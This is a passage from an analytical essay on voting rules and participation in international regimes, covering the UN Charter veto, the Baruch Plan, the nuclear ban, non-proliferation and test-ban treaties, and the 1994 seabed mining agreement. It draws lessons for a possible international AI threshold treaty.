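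The smaller states also obtained a promise that the Assembly would have to consider calling a conference to review the Charter if none had met within ten years. No permanent member could veto the call. John Foster Dulles, an American adviser at San Francisco, later said that only this provision had made it possible to secure acceptance of the Charter, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* reports that no such conference took place in 1955 or in the years that followed. Even if one had met, any permanent member could have blocked the changes it recommended by refusing to ratify them.

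### Article 27 and the amendment rule

Under Article 27, each of the Council's 15 members has one vote. A procedural decision needs any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes including those of all five permanent members, although a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully. Until an amendment enlarged the Council in 1965, it had 11 members and decisions needed seven votes.

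In practice, a permanent member can stop a decision only by voting against it. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in the summer of 1950, so it could not block the Council's resolutions on the Korean War.

Any seven of the ten elected members can also block a decision, because a proposal needs nine votes and the five permanent members can supply only five. But the elected members cannot pass a proposal that even one permanent member opposes.

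A permanent member can also veto the removal of its own veto. Under Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, an amendment must be adopted by two-thirds of the Assembly and then ratified by two-thirds of all members, including every permanent member. This was one reason small states at San Francisco wanted an explicit right to withdraw, according to American minutes published by the Office of the Historian, but the Charter contains no such right.

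Evatt had been willing to let the great powers lead during a transition if others could change the rules afterwards. The amendment rule made the transitional arrangement permanent. The same could happen in a threshold regime that gave developer states a veto for its early years, unless the treaty also set an end date for the veto.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 members to propose ways to control atomic energy. To prepare its position, the United States relied on a committee of officials led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of technical consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, gives a detailed account of their work and the negotiations that followed.

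Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy require most of the same materials and plants, so a country with a civilian programme is already some way towards a bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an international authority that would own and operate the dangerous plants itself, from the uranium mines onwards, rather than rely on inspectors to police national ones. Individual countries would run the safer activities. Anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave.

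The consultants thought of the plan as a warning system. They estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could go to war in the meantime. The report proposed no penalties. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the consultants left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

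### Baruch's plan and the order of steps

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and insisted on punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable, but Truman approved it.

In his speech of June 14, 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority and added penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its work. The Security Council would decide the punishment, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch stressed that this exception to the veto covered only atomic energy. The American delegation later argued that the exception did not weaken the Charter, because states would accept it freely by joining the treaty.

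The plan would take effect in stages:

1. Countries would agree on a treaty and create the authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks.
2. The authority would take over dangerous plants and license and inspect other activities, with punishments in place for violations.
3. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and complete the transfer of its knowledge to the authority.

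Baruch gave no dates for American disarmament. Truman wrote to him in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Under the Commission's later version of the plan, the Commission would decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin. A majority friendly to the United States would therefore have had a large say in when it disarmed.

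The United States and the Soviet Union would formally give up the same veto, but the United States expected to win most votes and the Soviet Union expected to lose them. The punishment for a violation could be war, so in terms of the participation condition, the rule left the Americans with a small chance of a serious loss and the Soviets with a large one. Time magazine reported that delegates praised the speech in public and privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

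### The Soviet reply

In response, Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order on June 19. States would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. A system of control would follow, and the veto would remain. The United States had the only bombs, so it would have to disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked. It had also sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet forces.

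Gromyko's objections went well beyond the veto. He called international ownership of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's economy. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused permanent inspectors on its territory.

Gromyko explained the voting problem most clearly in a March 1947 speech to the Security Council, published as Gromyko (1947), *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council*. He argued that the control body's majority might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. This forecast was realistic. In 1948, the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions.

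Restoring the veto over punishments would not have removed this fear, since the authority would still have made many routine decisions about Soviet plants. The Commission's majority instead tried to limit the authority's discretion by proposing that the treaty set principles for distributing plants and stockpiles around the world, so that the authority could not give one side a military advantage. This was a form of the smaller mandate that a threshold regime could offer a developer state, but it did not change the Soviet position in 1947.

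### Why the vote of 10 to 0 settled nothing

On December 30, 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council on December 31, and some histories give that as the date of the vote.

The Commission could only recommend a plan to limit the veto, and the Soviet Union could block that plan with its veto in the Council. Even without a Soviet veto, the plan would have been of little use to the United States unless the Soviet Union joined.

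The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission's second report also won 10 votes that September, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. It tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Assembly suspended the Commission's work that November.

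### Whether the veto clause sank the plan

The case against Baruch's clause begins with Gromyko's first speech. His only direct response to the American proposal was to defend the veto. The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, argued that the clause let the Soviet Union reject the plan "for the wrong reason". The Soviets could defend a principle on which the great powers had built the UN instead of explaining what was wrong with the controls.

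Bechhoefer also thought the Americans missed an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Nobody established which cases it meant. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness, but Baruch had resigned after the December 1946 vote, so his successors were at least as responsible.

A rival interpretation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any plan that denied him one. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines his cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but it placed them within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.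 The Soviet Union was losing the public argument because it seemed to oppose all verification, as one of its scientific advisers had warned Molotov in October. The cables are therefore weak evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement.

Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He was in a good position to judge, but he was speaking from memory and did not claim that Stalin had told him this. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also attributes the refusal to the Soviet bomb programme, and describes Stalin as close to a bomb. That overstates how close he was in 1946, since the first Soviet test was still almost three years away. The programme's early start also does not prove that Stalin would never have stopped it, because a government can build a weapon partly to have something to trade.

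The rival reading still fits the evidence better. Without the veto clause, the plan would have been easier to defend, but it would still have required the Soviets to accept foreign management of their plants and foreign surveys of their uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. Negotiators spent much of 1947 and early 1948 on ownership, inspection and the order of steps, and could not agree on those either. Truman would not disarm until the controls worked, and his delegation never specified what would count as working, so even a Soviet leader with no bomb programme would have had good reason to refuse.

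## The nuclear ban treaty and the states that stayed away

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments wrote their nuclear treaties to accommodate the states that had the bomb, until a large majority of governments wrote one without them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has joined. States that don't build frontier AI could likewise write an AI treaty without the United States and China if they lose patience with them.

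### How a majority wrote the treaty

States usually negotiate disarmament treaties at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its 65 members decide by consensus and have not agreed on a treaty since the early 1990s. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa therefore took the idea of a ban to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

A UN working group discussed a nuclear ban treaty in 2016, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. That August the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, approved a mandate for talks by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate on December 23 by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

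The nuclear-armed states did not yet have a common position. In the October vote, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed the talks; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and North Korea voted in favour. The United States had written to its NATO allies beforehand, urging them to vote no rather than abstain and to stay out of any negotiations, and of those allies only the Netherlands abstained.

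The mandate applied the Assembly's rules to the talks, so a two-thirds majority could decide the text. The 38 opponents had cast fewer than a quarter of the yes and no votes in October, and they would have needed more than a third to block anything. If they had all attended, they could have argued for changes, but they would probably have lost and made the result look more legitimate.

When the talks opened on March 27, 2017, the American ambassador Nikki Haley stood outside the hall with her British and French colleagues and announced that about 40 countries would not take part. She asked whether anyone believed North Korea would agree to a ban. The Netherlands, under pressure from its parliament, was the only NATO member to attend.

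The conference adopted the treaty on July 7 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against it and Singapore abstaining. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it." They argued that a ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which in their view had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also rejected in advance any claim that the treaty contributed to customary international law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty. China and Russia, which agreed with them on little else about nuclear weapons, joined them in a similar statement in October 2018.

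Under the Assembly's voting rules, the majority could decide what the treaty said, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

### Why refusing was easy

The ban treaty offered a nuclear-armed state very little in return for joining. Almost every government willing to join had already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, never to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states benefited from that promise whether or not they joined the ban.

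Joining would also expose nuclear-armed states to a large loss. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons out of operation immediately and destroy them by a deadline the members set (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). In 2022 the members chose ten years, with a possible extension. The state must also submit its disarmament plan for approval at a meeting where it has one vote. It cannot exempt itself from any article, and withdrawal takes 12 months, or longer if the state is at war when the 12 months end.

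A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty before or after it disarms, and disarming first gives it more control over the process. Either way, its rivals can keep their weapons. The treaty has no provision that delays one state's disarmament until the others have joined.

### Three treaties and three entry rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty accommodates the states that already had the bomb. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five must pursue disarmament talks "in good faith", but the treaty sets no deadline for finishing them.

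The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. France, India and Brazil had abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968, according to IAEA records. France and China joined only in 1992, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes. The regime therefore worked for two decades without two of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, as long as the two largest nuclear powers were in it. An AI threshold regime has less room for absences because there are only two main developer states.

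Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments. Every other member that sits on the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors has the same veto, so dozens of states can block an amendment. Even without a veto, the five could avoid unwanted duties, because an amendment binds only the members that ratify it. The veto mainly stops the other members from adding a stricter rule for themselves, and they could still adopt that rule in a separate treaty, as many did with the nuclear ban treaty in 2017.

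In 1995, 25 years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a limited time. The decision needed only a simple majority, so the states without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the five that had them. The members made the treaty permanent in return for political promises on disarmament and a stronger review process. Shorter extensions would have let the states without nuclear weapons ask regularly what the five had done to earn the next one. Non-developer states could gain similar influence over a threshold regime by giving it an expiry date, although developer states could also use that date to leave.

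The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions. When India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. A majority vote was enough to adopt the text, but the condition for its entry into force was much harder to meet. The treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its annex has ratified it, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026).

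The list names 44 states that had research or power reactors during the negotiations. Nine of their ratifications are still missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. In September 2026, thirty years after President Clinton signed the treaty, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reported that it had still not taken effect.

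The list had a sensible purpose, since Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. But India saw its inclusion as an attempt to coerce it and refused to sign. The list also lets states without nuclear weapons, such as Egypt, keep the treaty from taking effect.

The ban treaty needed any 50 ratifications, so no particular state could hold it up.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Test Ban Treaty | Ban treaty |
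|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1968 | 1996 | 2017 |
| Ratifications needed | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other signatories | All 44 listed states | Any 50 states |
| Took effect | 1970 | Not yet | 2021 |
| Nuclear-armed states that have ratified and not withdrawn | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | Britain, France | None |
| Who can block an amendment | Any of the five recognised nuclear states, or any member on the IAEA board | Any member that votes against it | More than a third of members |

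The test ban has probably affected nuclear-armed states' behaviour more than the ban treaty has, even though it looks like the worst of the three in the table. Its supporters built a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions, which already operates provisionally. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test, although the United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020. Several governments may have had no need to test. Still, states can observe a rule and build the means to check it before the rule becomes legally binding. Supporters of a treaty on AI thresholds could likewise set up a testing network while they wait for the United States and China to ratify it.

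### The members and their first review

In October 2020, when the ban treaty was close to 50 ratifications, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, calling their decision a strategic error and asking them to reverse it. The letter suggests that American officials thought the treaty could do some harm to their interests. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify on October 24, and the treaty took effect 90 days later.

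By the end of November 2026, the nuclear ban treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica. Together they make up a majority of the world's countries. Growth has slowed, from 50 new members in the treaty's first three years to 25 in the next six. Scoop's *‘Dangerous Nuclear Rhetoric And Threats’ Trigger Stark Wake-Up Call* already put the total at 73 in March 2025. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa are members. No NATO country has joined, nor have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which also rely on American nuclear protection.

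The absence of states such as Germany and Italy matters because the treaty could hinder nuclear-armed states through their partners. Article 1 forbids members to host another state's nuclear weapons or to help anyone with a banned activity. If either country joined, the United States would have to remove the bombs it keeps there. This approach might work better with AI, where a treaty could forbid members to host or buy a model above a certain threshold. It too would be effective only if the hosts and large customers joined.

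The first review conference met in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Members agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off a decision on a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they called on all other states to join the treaty and criticised "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

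The treaty has trouble over money because the states that carried out nuclear tests are not members. It makes a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries it harmed. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested, are both members and must look after their own victims with whatever help other members provide. The absence of nuclear-armed states also made consensus easier to reach at the conference, because nobody there had to defend a nuclear arsenal.

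### The evidence on stigma

Supporters hoped the treaty would stigmatize nuclear weapons, so that voters, investors and allied governments would come to see them much as they see chemical weapons. Few expected it to disarm anyone directly. Their model was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared and the United States largely stopped using them. The example has become less encouraging since 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. Landmines were also far less important to the great powers than nuclear weapons are.

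The clearest sign that the treaty affected investors comes from ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in the world. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York, ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of tobacco and nuclear weapons, together worth about €3.3 billion. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate it. Nuclear weapons met this test because of the ban treaty, even though the Netherlands had voted against the treaty.

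Broader figures come from *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports by the Dutch peace group PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main group behind the treaty. Its researchers search financial databases for loans, share issues and holdings above a minimum size in about two dozen companies that help make nuclear weapons. They found 338 banks, pension funds and other institutions with such investments in 2021, 287 in the edition of early 2024 and 260 in the 2025 edition. But the value of the shares and bonds these investors held in the companies rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion between the last two editions.

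Fewer institutions were therefore investing, but the companies did not run short of money. Rising share prices can explain the higher value. The fall in the number of investors may have causes other than the treaty, and the reports have no comparison group unaffected by the treaty to rule these out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European funds relaxed their rules against investing in arms makers. Even a large sell-off would probably do little to a company whose main customer is the Pentagon, and it would do nothing to Russian, Chinese or North Korean state factories.

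Opinion polls in allied countries suggest more support for the treaty. YouGov surveyed six NATO countries for ICAN in late 2020 and found that between 77% and 89% of respondents favoured joining. However, ICAN is a campaign group, and most respondents had probably never weighed the treaty against the alliance.

*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) tested whether public support for joining the treaty would survive opposing arguments. The study surveyed about 1,300 people in Japan and randomly assigned some to read arguments against joining or to learn that others opposed it. Among those who saw no such message, about 75% supported joining and 18% opposed it. None of the messages turned the majority against the treaty. In a similar US experiment by the same researchers, published in 2022, roughly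 two-thirds of Americans supported the treaty at first, but official arguments against it moved opinion noticeably. The difference may reflect Japan's experience of nuclear attack.

The Dutch results are more useful for judging what a government would do. In *When do the Dutch want to join the nuclear ban treaty?*, Onderco, Smetana and colleagues (2021) asked people under what conditions their country should join. Respondents were much keener to join alongside NATO allies or nuclear-armed states than to join alone. A simple yes-or-no poll therefore overstates the pressure on an allied government to join first.

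Supporters also point to the language of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states. In November 2022 its leaders called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the ban treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats at their first meeting. The timing is consistent with the treaty having influenced the G20, but Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, so the other leaders had a reason to object even without the treaty.

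These findings suggest that the treaty influenced some investors and gave campaigners in allied countries a popular demand. No allied government has met that demand by joining. Germany sent observers to the members' first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in 2025.

### Whether it changed any arsenal

The treaty's critics have the stronger evidence on weapons. In March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. By ICAN's own count, the nine nuclear-armed states spent roughly $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

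Warhead counts and budgets show no sign of when the treaty took effect. This doesn't prove that the treaty made no difference, because nobody knows how large the arsenals would have been without it.

Critics add that public pressure works better in democracies. A campaign can persuade a Dutch pension fund or the German parliament, but a similar campaign in Russia or China would have little freedom to organise. Stigma could therefore weaken NATO's nuclear policy without changing Russia's or China's. Supporters reply that democracies can at least stop treating the threat of mass killing as a normal policy. The critics' objection would also apply to an AI ban that relied on public shame, because it would probably put more pressure on American companies than on Chinese ones.

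### Whether it strained the older treaty

The nuclear-weapon states also argued that a second treaty would divide the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One worry is that the ban treaty does not require the stronger inspection system that many governments adopted after the 1990s, although members must keep their existing obligations to the IAEA and accept at least the agency's standard inspections. Some critics also think that Article 18 puts the ban treaty above the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it preserves members' duties under other treaties only "where those obligations are consistent with" the ban treaty. These problems remain mostly hypothetical, since no member of the ban treaty has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

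The older treaty is nevertheless in trouble. Its four-week review conference in New York ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace this failure largely to a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward.

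At the 2015 NPT review conference, two years before the ban treaty existed, the United States rejected a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. At the 2022 review conference, Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupied. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that each of the three review conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue.

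The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final 2026 draft, which mentioned the ban treaty, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). His complaint was about Iran. This is good evidence that the ban treaty did not cause the failure to reach consensus, although it cannot rule out a gradual loss of goodwill. IPS also reports that few delegations said much about the ban treaty.

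The conference also helps explain why so many governments had wanted another treaty. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements, worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Later drafts dropped a call for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that making the treaty permanent had not given the five a permanent right to their weapons. The other members, however, defeated an American attempt to remove support for the test ban.

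The consensus rule let Iran block an agreement as easily as the United States could. It also means that members without nuclear weapons cannot impose a commitment on the five, however large their majority. The failed draft would at least have required the next conference, in 2031, to hold structured discussions of the five's reports on their own arsenals, where the other members could have questioned them.

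## The seabed mining regime and voting by chambers

Governments rewrote the rules for mining the deep seabed to accommodate states that had stayed out, which supporters of the nuclear ban treaty never did with their treaty. A large majority adopted the seabed rules in 1982 over American opposition. In 1994 governments dropped most of what the United States had objected to and introduced chambered voting, which lets a majority within any one defined group of members block a decision. Nearly all the other industrial states then joined. The United States stayed out, and since 2025 it has been using its own law to process companies' applications to mine the international seabed.

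### What Part XI gave the Authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers many uses of the sea, including shipping and fishing. Its Part XI deals with the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1970s only a few countries had companies that might be able to collect the nodules from several kilometres down, and other countries feared that these companies would take the best sites first. Part XI therefore declared the minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and put mining under a new body, the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. Every state that joins the Convention also joins the Authority.

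The Authority could license companies and states to mine, and it would also mine through its own company, the Enterprise. An applicant had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority kept one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Contractors had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. During an initial 25-year period, a ceiling linked to growth in nickel demand would limit production and protect mines on land.

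In the Authority's Assembly, each member had one vote, and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority. A Council of 36 members handled most of the work. The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4* required a two-thirds majority in the Council for some important decisions and three-quarters for others. A few, including the adoption of mining rules, needed consensus, meaning that no member formally objected.

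### Why the United States voted against it

The conference adopted the Convention on April 30, 1982, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, whose reasons had little to do with mining. Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained.

President Reagan accepted most of the Convention but rejected Part XI. His administration objected to the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and complained that the United States had no assured seat on the Council. That complaint was only partly right. Part XI reserved a seat for "the largest consumer" of the minerals, which at the time was probably the United States. But the United States would have lost that seat if another country had overtaken it in consumption, and the seat carried only one of the Council's 36 votes. The Soviet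 bloc had at least three guaranteed seats.

The amendment rule was harder to defend. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If the conference had not agreed on changes after five years, three-quarters of the members could adopt amendments anyway, and these would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. A state that disliked the new rules could escape them only by leaving the whole Convention, including the parts it valued.

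A Council veto would not have solved the administration's problem, because the duties it disliked most were in the treaty itself, as Article X had been in the League of Nations Covenant. The United States could also fall back on a 1980 law that allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to issue American companies licenses to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it. In 1984 the United States and seven other industrial states, including Britain, France, Japan and West Germany, agreed to avoid licensing overlapping sites.

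### Seats and chambers in the 1994 Agreement

The Convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993 and was due to take effect a year later. By July 1994 it had 61 ratifications, nearly all from developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). These countries were about to run a mining authority without most of the states that could pay for it or had mining companies. The UN Secretary-General had been holding talks on the problem since 1990, and on July 28 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions.

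The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. To take effect, it needed 40 states, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed mining, five of which had to be developed countries. This ensured that some mining states would be members, but no single one could hold up the Agreement, whereas any of the 44 states on the test ban's list can hold up that treaty. The Agreement took effect in 1996.

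The seabed mining regime guarantees a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect, November 16, 1994. The text does not name the United States, but no other country fits. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep its right to the seat even if China's economy became larger.

| Group | Seats | Who sits there | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
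| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals, including the largest economy | Its own |
| B | 4 | Four of the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Its own |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the minerals, at least two of them developing countries | Its own |
| D | 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as island states | Shared with developing countries in E |
| E | 18 | States chosen to balance the regions | Only the developing countries have one |

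The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, an important decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block it.

Suppose all 36 members vote and 33 support a proposal, nine more than a two-thirds majority requires. If all three opponents are in group A, they form a majority of that four-member chamber and the proposal fails. If one opponent is in each of groups A, B and C, no chamber has a majority against the proposal, so it passes.

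Under the 1982 rules, 13 opponents could defeat a decision that needed two-thirds, and 10 could defeat one that needed three-quarters. Now three opponents can be enough if they belong to the same small chamber. The developing countries gain much less from their own chamber because it is large. If it has 20 members, 11 of them must object to block a proposal, only two fewer than the 13 Council members from any chamber who could deny it a two-thirds majority.

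The United States could not block these decisions alone, since it would need two of the other three members of group A to side with it. Suppose everyone outside the group supports a proposal that the United States opposes, and each of the other three members independently has a 0.8 chance of siding with the United States. Its chance of defeat would be about 0.10, which is below the 0.13 limit that the imaginary state in the participation condition would accept. If each member's chance of siding with it were only 0.7, the chance of defeat would rise to about 0.22, and a state with that limit would stay out. For a state considering membership on these terms, the other members of its chamber matter more than the size of the regime.

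### Why a mining plan is hard to refuse

Mining plans have even stronger protection. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines each application and decides by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. The plan is also approved if the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days.

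Two of the 36 members could save a mine that the other 34 voted against if both sat in the same four-member chamber. The opponents would then have only two of that chamber's four votes, which is not a majority.

The 1982 text already protected recommended plans, so American negotiators did not gain this protection in 1994. The Council could refuse such a plan only by consensus, not counting the applicant's sponsor, so one other friendly member could save it. On this point, the 1994 Agreement was slightly worse for mining companies than the treaty Reagan had rejected.

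The difference between the two voting rules would matter in a threshold regime. Suppose the United States and China formed a chamber of two. Under the ordinary rule, both would have to object to stop a new limit on AI, since one of two is not a majority. But if model releases went ahead unless the members refused them the way the Council refuses mining plans, either state alone could block a refusal and so protect its own companies' models.

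### Money, amendments and the mining rules

The Agreement also created a 15-member Finance Committee, which decides important questions by consensus. The Council and Assembly must base decisions with budgetary effects on its recommendations. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget have seats on the committee, so each can hold up a recommendation on the budget or on how to share mining revenue. Their right to these seats lasts only until the Authority can cover its administrative costs from other income, while the American right to a Council seat does not expire.

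The Assembly lost some of its independence. On budgets, and on any subject the Council also handles, it can accept the Council's recommendation or send it back, but it cannot write its own. Wolfrum (1995) observed that the Authority's decisions often need one body to propose and another to approve, and that the Agreement had greatly strengthened this existing feature.

The review conference was dropped. An amendment on seabed mining can still bind members that have not ratified it once three-quarters of the members have, but the Council must first approve it by consensus. The United States' guaranteed seat on the Council would therefore let it veto such amendments.

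Mining regulations also still require consensus, so chambered voting does not apply to them. This helps explain why they are unfinished. The Authority has been working on a mining code since 2000, and negotiations will continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

### What the concession bought

By November 1998 the Convention had 130 members, including Germany, Japan, France, Britain, Russia and China. It now has 172 member states plus the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

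The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. The Agreement let signatories take part in the Authority as provisional members, and the United States did so until this option expired in November 1998. The full Senate has never voted on the treaty. Its Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and 17 to 4 in 2007, but ratification requires two-thirds of the senators voting. In 2012, 34 Republican senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it if all 100 voted.

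Many of their objections concerned provisions that the 1994 Agreement had not changed. One was Article 82 of the Convention, under which coastal states pay up to 7% of the value of oil, gas or minerals they extract from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The Authority distributes this money, and critics did not want an international body giving American revenue to other governments. They also feared that international tribunals would rule on American environmental policy. Others saw no need to join, since the United States already claimed the Convention's navigation rights as customary law and could defend them with its navy.

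Supporters, including Navy leaders and five Republican former secretaries of state, answered that the Council sets by consensus the rules for distributing Article 82 payments, so the United States could have used its guaranteed seat to block any distribution it disliked. They read the treaty correctly, but they did not address the complaint that the United States would have to pay at all.

The other states had therefore bargained with an administration that could not deliver ratification. Their concessions made the United States less likely to lose a vote, but the senators whose support was needed objected to duties that no vote could remove and thought the country would do well enough outside the treaty. A threshold regime would face the same risk if an American president negotiated it as a treaty, which 34 senators could later block.

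### Mining applications under American law

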